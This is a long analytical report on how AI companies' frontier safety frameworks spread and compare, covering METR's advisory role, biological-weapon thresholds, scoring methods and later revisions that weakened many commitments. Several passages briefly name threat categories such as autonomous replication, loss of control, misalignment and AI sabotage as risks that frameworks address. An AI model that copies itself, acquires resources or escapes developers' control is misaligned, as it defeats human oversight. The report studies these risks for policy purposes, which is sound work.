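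A company might also say that it has no frontier model for a policy to cover. This is reasonable for a small developer, and The Star describes Mistral as smaller than its American rivals in both adoption and revenue. But Naver, Cohere and G42 published frameworks anyway, as did NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips. Waiting also fits poorly with the if-then idea of committing in advance. By late 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a developer that waits until it reaches the frontier may not have long to write its policy.

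Open release is a more serious obstacle. Many of the safeguards in a framework require the developer to keep control of the model, so that it can watch for suspicious requests, suspend accounts or fix weaknesses discovered after launch. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Bengio and colleagues describe techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release, but researchers have reversed some of them by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better. Eleven of the twelve frameworks promise to protect the weights from theft, which is pointless once the developer has given them away. If an open-weight model reached a dangerous threshold, its developer might have no adequate safeguard except to withhold the model.

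Mistral has used an argument of this kind. Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report, quotes the company's complaint that the Future of Life Institute's index "penalises" open-weight models. Mistral said that the businesses that download its models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can build the safety controls they need. This makes sense for a bank that wants to restrict what its staff can do with a chatbot, but it doesn't help with a user who wants to build a weapon, since that person will choose not to have any controls. Mistral was also responding to a bad grade, and did not say that it lacked a framework because it releases its models openly.

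Developers of open-weight models can still write a safety framework, as Meta did in February 2025, when it was the best-known American company releasing such models. Meta's framework ruled out external release of any model that reached its "high" risk threshold. To do the same, a developer must accept that it may one day have to withhold a model, which is hard for a company whose business depends on open release.

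No Chinese signatory has published a Seoul-style framework, perhaps because a company gains little legitimacy at home by publishing one if Chinese regulators and customers do not ask for it. The Future of Life Institute attributes the grades of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation, and criticises the companies for deferring to their government on the most extreme risks.

But Z.ai pays some attention to opinion abroad. It signed the Seoul commitments and was one of the five companies that completed the index's questionnaire. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply. The argument also doesn't fit Mistral, whose home region has done more than most to regulate AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP he had expected more from Mistral for that reason.

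The remaining explanation, which has the most evidence, is that a company already has another document that it thinks is enough. IBM has its governance summary, and Samsung has its on-device framework. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a Chinese industry pledge, though one of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic". Mistral told AFP that it complies with the EU AI Act.

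Still, a company can have another document and also publish a framework. MLex reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google had all backed a new tool for reporting their safety practices to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. All five also published frameworks. Companies that had another document but no framework may have decided against writing one because of that document, or they may only have cited it when asked.

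Mistral may have a framework that it has not published. Zhu notes that the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to maintain a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. A company could meet both requirements without making its framework public, and METR would still be right to list it among the companies that had not published one.

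## Who carried the template from one company to the next?

The Seoul deadline explains why seven companies published frameworks within fifteen days, but not how they knew what to write. In research on policy diffusion, a carrier is a person or organisation that takes a policy from one adopter to another. Carriers leave evidence in acknowledgements, footnotes and borrowed phrases, and for AI frameworks much of that evidence points to METR.

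### METR's proposal and Anthropic's policy

The general idea comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published on 26 September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR wanted each developer to state which observations would show that a model was too dangerous to develop further, and which protections would have to be in place by then. The developer would also explain how it would catch early warning signs, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that it kept its commitments. METR supplied sample language for each part.

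Anthropic had published its framework a week earlier. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader approach that inspired the policy, and thanked the group for help with designing evaluations. METR, as ARC Evals is now called, has an obvious interest in presenting itself as the originator, so confirmation from the first company to use the idea matters.

Anthropic also sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which METR's proposal did not have. The levels were loosely copied from those the American government uses for laboratories handling dangerous germs. A language model from 2018 would be at level 1, and Anthropic's models of 2023 appeared to be at level 2. Anthropic hoped its policy would inspire other companies. From the start, they could borrow from METR's general outline or Anthropic's worked example.

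Some critics thought that people were confusing Anthropic's real policy with the ideal one that ARC Evals staff seemed to have in mind. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a commentary on the new policies, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, complaining of a "disconnect" between the two. If readers judge a company's document by its adviser's intentions, the adviser lends it credibility that the text may not deserve. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publishing its proposal, METR edited it because readers worried that it seemed to offer such policies as a substitute for regulation.

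METR also expected people to spread the practice. It predicted that several developers would soon have policies, that outsiders would compare and criticise those policies, and that the staff who had implemented them would become "immensely valuable" to whoever wrote later rules, partly as potential hires. DiMaggio and Powell called a similar process normative isomorphism, but METR was recommending it.

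### Britain's guidance and Google's footnotes

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. In October it published its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and called the central idea "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues explain this as defining rising levels of risk, with stricter measures for each. They judge Anthropic's policy against the guidance.

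In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the government, Anthropic welcomed British support for the idea and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spoke on the subject at the summit (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

Anthropic's policy was already public, so it cannot have come from the guidance. But British officials were involved early. By late October, METR's proposal referred to a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. Within weeks, the idea had support from an evaluator, a company and a government. The government could also put more pressure on companies than METR could, because a company that ignores a minister's request before an international summit may have to explain itself, whereas ignoring a non-profit's blog post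 carries little risk.

Google DeepMind used the British phrase in May 2024 in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed the framework. The company cited the British guidance, METR's proposal, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in a footnote, and at the end it thanked METR for its expertise. This is some of the clearest evidence of diffusion, because the company names its predecessors.

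A citation still does not show what Google DeepMind took from each source. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), the same interval Anthropic originally used. One company may have copied the other, or both may plan their work by the quarter.

Google DeepMind changed these references in two 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The second version, published in February, replaced the British phrase with "Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". The third, published in September, links to METR's list of published policies instead of the 2023 proposal. It also adds references to the technical reports of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

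The Forum has published its own brief on the components of a framework. Unlike METR, it is run by the companies it advises. Those companies know what is practical inside a large developer, but they have little reason to recommend anything that one of them would refuse to do.

### When does a catalogue become a checklist?

METR moved from proposing policies to comparing them. The first edition of its catalogue, published in August 2024, covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR updated the catalogue that November, and the March 2025 edition covered twelve companies. The December 2025 edition covered the same twelve, included their revisions, and quoted passages from the EU Code of Practice and SB 53 alongside the companies' own words.

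METR drew its catalogue's elements from the first three frameworks, and in March 2025 it checked whether the nine newer ones contained them too. This is a good way to measure how closely the newcomers resembled the pioneers, but it is poorly suited to finding what the newcomers had in common with one another. For instance, Cohere and NVIDIA both cover unlawful discrimination, which is not among the threats METR lists for the first three companies, and covering it did not raise their score.

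METR says it only describes the frameworks. *Published company policies*, its page listing them, warns that including a document is not an endorsement and that METR's own example drafts "do not represent recommendations". The same page offers help to developers considering a framework. An employee who had to write a policy before the Paris summit could still easily have read the August 2024 catalogue as a list of what a proper framework contains.

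The example drafts make that reading more natural. The August 2025 draft draws mainly on the EU Code of Practice and secondarily on the catalogue, as METR explains in the draft's introduction. The catalogue, which described what three companies had written, thus became material for other companies to copy. An earlier edition, which METR based on a draft of the EU code, came in English, French and simplified Chinese. China also has its own organizations that spread the template, such as the consultancy Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

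METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has developers begin with cheap tests. If a model scores above a set threshold, stricter measures take effect. One requires the company to halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its evaluation that its security is good enough. An outside organisation would audit compliance every year. However, METR leaves the thresholds blank, so a company could adopt this demanding structure but set thresholds that its models will not reach for years.

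The drafts based on the EU code appeared after all twelve companies had published, so they could have influenced only revisions. Some companies may have filled gaps when they revised. In December 2025, METR found that the frameworks of Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI each had at least one element they had lacked in March, although xAI's had also lost one. These companies could have used the catalogue as a checklist, but the EU code and SB 53 also called for several of the same elements during those months, and METR may have interpreted some passages differently the second time.

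### One adviser with many clients

METR tests models and advises on policy. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, according to its description of its partnerships. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the American government, said that METR had advised "many of the leading AI developers" on their frameworks. METR was still advising them that November, when its *Progress Report* (2025) also described a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by AI models and an assessment of an OpenAI model before its release.

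G42 is the most explicit case outside the United States. It names METR as a collaborator on its framework, which SaferAI co-wrote, and in a press release it credits both with helping to shape the sections on governance and reducing risk.

METR has ties to governments too. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is a partner and funder. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. METR's staff have also contributed to two evaluation standards. STREAM covers what companies should report about their tests, currently mainly those for chemical and biological weapons, and AEF-1 covers the independence and access of outside evaluators.

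The documents support the following links.

| Carrier | Recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Anthropic credits METR with inspiring its policy |
| METR | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind cites METR's proposal and thanks METR for its expertise |
| UK government, Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind cites all three |
| Frontier Model Forum | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind cites the Forum's technical reports |
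| METR, SaferAI | G42 | G42 names both as collaborators |
| METR | European AI Office | METR provides technical help under contract |

METR's reach is probably wider than the acknowledgements show, since a company need not name everyone who commented on a draft. But an acknowledgement can also exaggerate METR's influence, because thanking a respected non-profit makes a document look better even if METR's advice changed nothing.

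Staff who change employers can bring ideas with them without the source being acknowledged. For example, METR reported in 2025 that it had hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. He joined the team that measures what AI systems can do, so his move is evidence of a shared labour market but not of influence on a framework. Showing influence would require finding someone who worked on a framework at one organisation and then on a similar text at another.

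### Do companies with the same advisers write alike?

If shared experts made the frameworks alike, the same technical terms should appear in them. Magic's framework includes a danger called "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which an AI system acquires resources, copies itself and adjusts to new obstacles. METR used the same name in its 2023 proposal, for a subject it was already studying. The term is too specific for this to be a coincidence. Google DeepMind's first framework described a similar ability in different words, as a model's ability to obtain resources and run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

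The shared phrase shows that METR's work influenced Magic's text, but Magic could have taken it from METR's website without speaking to anyone there. Autonomous replication also did not become a standard concern. In its December 2025 summary of the threats each framework covers, METR lists it by name only for Magic.

G42's framework has one set of four levels for protecting models from theft and another set of four for preventing misuse. Google DeepMind's first framework also had separate levels for the two purposes, whereas Anthropic's 2023 announcement described a single set. The danger itself doesn't require two sets, so G42 or its advisers may have followed Google DeepMind.

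Another possible sign of borrowing is an exception for competition. METR's proposal allowed a developer to continue in some circumstances if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to stop them. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's later exception also depends on what rivals do and requires a public admission. The duty to admit it is a less obvious idea than the exception itself, which any company might want, so it is slightly better evidence of borrowing.

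The nine elements in METR's catalogue allow a rough test of whether ties to METR made a difference. The test excludes the first three frameworks because METR took the elements from them. Of the other nine companies, Meta and Amazon have been METR's testing partners, and METR helped G42 draft its framework. By METR's December 2025 count, these three companies average 8.7 of the nine elements, and the other six average 6.0. If ties to METR made no difference, three companies picked at random from the nine would average at least 8.7 about once in 21 times.

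This is weak support for the idea that shared advisers produce similar texts. Meta and Amazon are rich enough to afford both longer policies and outside tests. They may have started working with METR after they wrote their frameworks. Some of the other six may also have had METR's advice, which would make the comparison meaningless. Microsoft's framework has all nine elements, though METR doesn't list Microsoft as a testing partner. METR also did the counting, and it may have recognised its own ideas more readily than other people's.

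The frameworks are less alike in their specific numbers. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after each sixfold increase in effective compute, which combines model size, the amount of training data and improvements in algorithms. METR's draft for developers behind the frontier sets the interval at fourfold. The numbers differ even though METR helped Google DeepMind and both used the same unusual measure.

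### Shared expertise and shared mistakes

Companies have good practical reasons to use the same advisers. Few people know how to test what a model can do when someone is determined to make it do harm. In its draft for less advanced developers, METR tells testers to retrain the model for harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools and try several copies working together, since an attacker who had stolen the weights could do all of these. A company writing its first framework might think it was enough to ask the model some dangerous questions. An adviser who has worked with five developers can also warn the sixth about a problem the others have met.

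The same arrangement also spreads errors. METR's August 2025 draft includes a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. To decide whether a model has reached it, a developer compares the model's test scores with those of three models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released with extra safeguards as a precaution. METR presumes that a model with similar scores has reached the threshold, but says later evidence could change this. If the tests measure the wrong skills, every company that adopts this wording will make the same mistake, and the agreement between their results will make the mistake harder to notice.

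Two companies that had designed their tests separately might have disagreed, which would have given them a reason to check again. The lack of this check became a practical concern in 2026, when faults occurred at outside evaluators that serve several developers.

An evaluator may also be reluctant to criticise companies it depends on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests as informal pilots, for which companies provided private access and computing credits without formally committing to continue. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models, which it discloses.

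Money is therefore probably a smaller problem than access. METR can test downloadable models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, without permission, but it needs a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model or confidential safety evidence. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop cooperating, which would make METR's advice much less useful to everyone else.

Some kinds of advice carry more risk than others. If METR persuades ten companies to use the same biological test, a flaw in that test could leave all ten wrong about their models. Little can go wrong if it persuades them to name the person responsible for their framework. The best protection would be for someone outside this small circle to check the test's result directly, for instance by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks and measuring how much the models help.

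## How alike are the published texts?

The companies shared advisers and a deadline, but how similar their promises are depends partly on how one compares the texts. Two studies of the same twelve companies' frameworks give figures as far apart as 82% and 18%.

### Counting the parts

The 82% is based on the nine elements in METR's December 2025 catalogue. Across the twelve companies' frameworks, those elements could appear 108 times, and they appear 89 times. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven include protections for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine specify when evaluations take place, and nine have a condition for halting deployment. Eight have a condition for halting development. Seven include a commitment to full capability elicitation, which means trying hard to draw out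 everything a model can do before judging it.

Researchers call this method presence coding. A coder decides whether each element is in a text, and two texts count as more alike the more elements they share. The method is quick, easy for others to check, and good at exposing gaps. Cohere's framework has only four of the nine elements, and Naver's and NVIDIA's have five each.

However, the result depends on which elements are on the list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine because the list was drawn from their frameworks. The other nine companies have 62 of a possible 81, or 77%. All twelve companies have three of the elements, which are among the easiest to satisfy. Without those three, the overall figure for the twelve companies falls to 74%.

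The results also depend on how the coder divides up the text. METR treats halting deployment and halting development as separate elements. Eleven of the twelve frameworks would have a halting condition if either one counted, but only six would if both were required. Zhu, who counts individual commitments, warns that splitting one commitment into three can change a result even though the company has promised nothing more.

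A bigger weakness is that every element counts equally, however weak the wording. NVIDIA's vague mention of pausing "when necessary" counts as much as OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical threshold. xAI counts as having capability thresholds, but its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, as METR quotes it, requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. A model capable of explaining how to make a weapon would therefore pass if it refused 96% of those questions.

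Presence coding can also miss similarities. It would record that Naver's framework and Google DeepMind's first one both have an evaluation schedule, but not that both schedules use three months and a sixfold increase, which is a much better sign of copying.

### Scoring the detail

The 18% comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), whose *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks how far each framework describes the practices of older high-risk industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions:

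- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it had reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards and whether the company checks that they keep working.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

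Each company could score from 0 to 100% on each criterion. A bare mention scored 10%, a structured approach with important gaps scored 50%, and commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores. The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be.

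Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table below shows these scores alongside the number of METR's elements in each framework.

| Company | Elements present (of 9) | Score for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
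| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Both studies used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues also used xAI's text of August 2025. Neither study covers the third version of Anthropic's policy, which appeared in February 2026. By June, METR listed version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy.

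The companies fall in a similar order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. But the six companies with all nine elements range from 18% to 34%, so frameworks with the same METR count can differ almost twofold in detail.

The overall figures differ widely because the two studies used different benchmarks. METR began with what three AI companies had already written, while Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company had met. A set of frameworks can therefore score high on the first benchmark and low on the second.

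Neither figure proves ceremonial adoption, because both studies looked only at texts and ceremonial adoption is about conduct. A company that published little would score badly even if it was careful, and one that made detailed promises could score well while ignoring them. Stelling and colleagues also say that they assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could set its threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still do well on that criterion. A low score does suggest that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept its word, which would suit an honest company with cautious lawyers as well as a ceremonial adopter.

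Scoring for detail also requires more judgement than counting elements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI received the highest score, 50%, on stopping development when safeguards fall short. Yet xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances, and METR does not credit it with a condition for halting development. Microsoft's commitment sounds firmer, since it says it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, but it is among the eight companies that scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score, so readers can at least dispute such decisions.

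Researchers at SaferAI, which co-wrote G42's framework, did the study and ranked G42 third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by several SaferAI researchers, so G42 may have scored well partly because the people who advised it and the people who graded it shared an idea of what makes a good framework.

### How good could a framework be?

A company that adopted, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. It would score highest on governance, at 75% against a median of 20%, and lowest on analysis and evaluation, at 39% against 17%. It would score 54% on treatment and 47% on identification, against medians of 21% and 16%.

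The general outline of the frameworks spread much further than the best version of each part. If companies had studied one another's frameworks and adopted the strongest parts, the median would be much closer to the composite. The best provisions are scattered across companies. OpenAI has a strong advisory committee, G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, which Stelling and colleagues regard as the leaders in capability.

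The composite is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that were too generous. A company far behind the frontier can also make ambitious promises more easily, because it is less likely to have to keep them soon.

### One biological threshold, five wordings

Comparing what the frameworks say about biological weapons is the best test of whether companies mean the same thing, since almost every company's framework covers them. The wordings below come from the versions METR excerpted in December 2025. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

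| Company and threshold | Who gets help | How much help | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them |
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
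| Microsoft, High (one of two routes) | A "medium-skilled actor", for instance with a scientific education | "Meaningful uplift" | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI | Carry out unspecified "reference scenarios" |
| G42, biological threats (one of two routes) | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" | "Enabling", for example by detailed advice or automation | Develop a biological weapon |

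All five companies worry that a model could let many more people make a terrible weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI describe these people in nearly the same words, but "basic technical background" is an ordinary enough phrase that the two teams could have chosen it separately.

The frameworks differ in details that could change a decision. Google DeepMind defines the person a model helps by resources, while the other four use skill or education. A model that helped only trained biologists with no money might cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, because those biologists have few resources but aren't novices.

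The companies also disagree about when the task is complete. Suppose a model gives real help to an engineer with one introductory biology course who wants to make a known pathogen, but no help with releasing it. This case fits OpenAI's definition but does not clearly fit Anthropic's or Microsoft's, which include deploying or delivering the weapon. G42 would have to decide whether making the pathogen counts as developing a weapon, and Google DeepMind would have to estimate the additional harm.

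OpenAI and Amazon use different baselines, and the difference matters more as time passes. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021, so rivals' later releases don't affect the result. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond other publicly available research and tools. If a rival released a dangerous model that anyone could download, Amazon's own model would add less to what was already available and might fall below the threshold without becoming any safer.

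None of the five puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help, or gives any other number. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for putting their capability thresholds into numbers. Magic is more precise about hacking, where one of its warning signs is a model that cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold.

### Do "High" and "Critical" mark the same ability?

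OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all use the labels High and Critical, but for different abilities. If a model made it much easier for someone with little skill to develop and deliver a known biological weapon, Microsoft would call this Critical. OpenAI would normally call it High, because it reserves Critical for highly dangerous new threats and for models that need no human help. Amazon's only threshold for biological weapons is called "critical", but it is close to OpenAI's High. It covers a model with which a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

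Meta's labels instead measure how close a model comes to making a particular catastrophe possible. A model is High if it would help significantly with one of Meta's threat scenarios but would not enable anyone to complete it. A model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out the scenario and Meta would have no adequate way to reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this threshold depend on what else is available. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own was not Critical.

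The companies agree more about how to respond to each risk level than about which abilities place a model there. OpenAI and Meta both withhold a model rated High until they have reduced the risk, and both stop development at Critical if they lack adequate safeguards. If two companies each report a High model, an official could reasonably expect similar precautions but shouldn't assume that the models have similar abilities.

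The thresholds for automated AI research are even less alike. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. Anthropic's lower threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. One of Google DeepMind's is a model that could replace any of the company's AI capabilities research teams at about the same cost. Summaries label all three "AI R&D", though models could easily reach them years apart, or only months apart if progress is fast.

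### Which dangers do they cover?

The frameworks largely agree on two dangers in METR's list of threats, and much less on the rest. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons (all but Cohere's), and eleven cover cyberattacks or malicious software (all but Naver's). Only six list automated AI research. Three list loss of control or misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's list manipulation.

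Even on cyberattacks, the frameworks agree less than they appear to. Anthropic's version 2.2 listed them as a risk to investigate, without a settled threshold or safeguards. xAI relied on its ordinary policy of refusing harmful requests, because outside tests had found its models less skilled than human professionals. Cohere's framework addresses malware in general, while Meta's describes an AI that could carry out an entire break-in at a well-protected company without human help.

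Cohere explains some of its omissions. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because, it says, research into these dangers is still immature. That reason is debatable, but it shows that Cohere considered the usual list before departing from it. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies do not explain why they excluded a risk.

### Could a computer compare them?

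A researcher could compare the frameworks using text embeddings instead of counting elements or scoring detail. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if the passages have little in common. The researcher could calculate this for every pair of frameworks, then repeat it for later versions to see whether the companies' frameworks were becoming more alike.

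This would save a lot of reading and might find similarities that nobody had thought to look for. But it is better at detecting whether two passages are about the same subject than whether they make the same promise. For example, the hypothetical company Alder treats its threshold as crossed unless tests rule the ability out, while Birch, the other hypothetical company, does so only once the ability is proven.

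A crude version of the method that only counts words gives the sentences in their frameworks a similarity of 0.87, although the two rules lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is unclear. Embedding models consider context and can do better, but they too can place a sentence close to its negation.

Frameworks would also look similar because they all discuss AI, weapons and safeguards. A researcher would need a comparison, such as the same companies' privacy policies, to find out whether the frameworks were unusually similar. Long passages could distort the average too. Amazon spends nearly three pages on its security arrangements, so one sentence about halting development would hardly affect the result. Embeddings are therefore most useful for finding pairs of passages for a person to read.

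### What nearly everyone leaves out

Companies can also be alike in what they do not promise. Stelling and colleagues found several such omissions:

- Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%.
- All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.
- The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.
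- No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company could set a measurable risk tolerance by stating, for example, that it accepts less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. xAI and OpenAI come closest to this because they say how large a harm must be to count as severe. xAI's threshold, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, is far lower than OpenAI's. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so outsiders cannot check whether its safeguards are strong enough.

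*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international risk management standards and reports related gaps. The frameworks often did not define risk, justify their thresholds or connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm. Most were also unclear about the resources for risk management that the Seoul signatories had promised to provide. These findings support the scoring study but are not independent of it, because several SaferAI researchers worked on the comparison and one of them, Siméon Campos, is an author of both.

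In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that the frameworks also neglect how companies would respond together to a disaster, focusing instead on how each company would prevent one. He blames incentives, because a company that prepares for an emergency pays for it while everyone benefits. His argument is plausible, but he does not count how many frameworks have this gap.

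Shared omissions are a form of convergence if the companies have become more alike in what they leave out. One set of scores can't show a change over time, but there is at least one example. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort to find new categories of risk. By the time of the scoring study, the framework no longer included it, which made it more like the other companies' frameworks.

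Copying is only one possible reason the frameworks share omissions. Nobody knows how to calculate the annual probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, so twelve companies could have left it out independently. Technical difficulty doesn't explain why they also omit a promise not to suppress outside evaluators' reports, which any company could add in a sentence. But every company might prefer to control bad news about its products, and that shared interest explains the missing promise at least as well as copying does.

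### Different products and a young field

Companies can reasonably reply to much of this that their frameworks should differ where their businesses do, and that more uniform ones might be worse. Ziosi and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly make frontier AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it inside much larger organisations. It makes sense for Microsoft to use its existing corporate auditors and for Anthropic to create a new post. G42 says it may test models in Arabic or Hindi if they work in those languages, and NVIDIA has rules for software that customers use to retrain models.

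The field is also young, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes the variation between frameworks to this. Stelling and colleagues accept that the low scores they gave may be natural in an industry without decades of practice. They add that flexible language may be appropriate if a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn, but is a more serious weakness if outsiders are meant to hold the company to its word.

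Each reply explains some differences better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell very similar models, so different products do not explain why OpenAI's biological threshold stops at creating the weapon while Anthropic's includes using it. The field's youth fits the low scores for measuring risk, which even the best provisions barely improve. It also fits companies' more precise descriptions of security, where they can borrow from decades of practice, than of safeguards against misuse.

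It fits governance much less well. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and auditors, yet governance has the widest gap between the median framework and the best provisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, including Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, which are all old and large enough to employ auditors.

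## Have revisions made the frameworks stronger or weaker?

Seven of the twelve companies have replaced their first framework at least once. The other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had not issued a second version by September 2026. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared each commitment across successive versions to see how it had changed.

### Comparing two versions

Zhu collected 43 framework files, including nine that companies had replaced without changing the version label. The collection also includes each company's account of what it changed, such as a changelog, a marked-up copy or an announcement. Zhu traced 12 of 19 revisions in full.

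Zhu counts as a commitment any statement that commits a company to a practice, whether the wording is as firm as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu looked for the counterpart of each older commitment in the newer version and classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Commitments with no predecessor count as "added".

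A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording alone doesn't count. Microsoft, for example, used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, which counts as a weakening. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another also counts as a weakening.

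### Which way did the promises move?

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, weakening, removing or relocating 230 of them (75%), and added 173 new ones. The last two columns of the table show the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the company's own account, on a strict and a lenient reading.

| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
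|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
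| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

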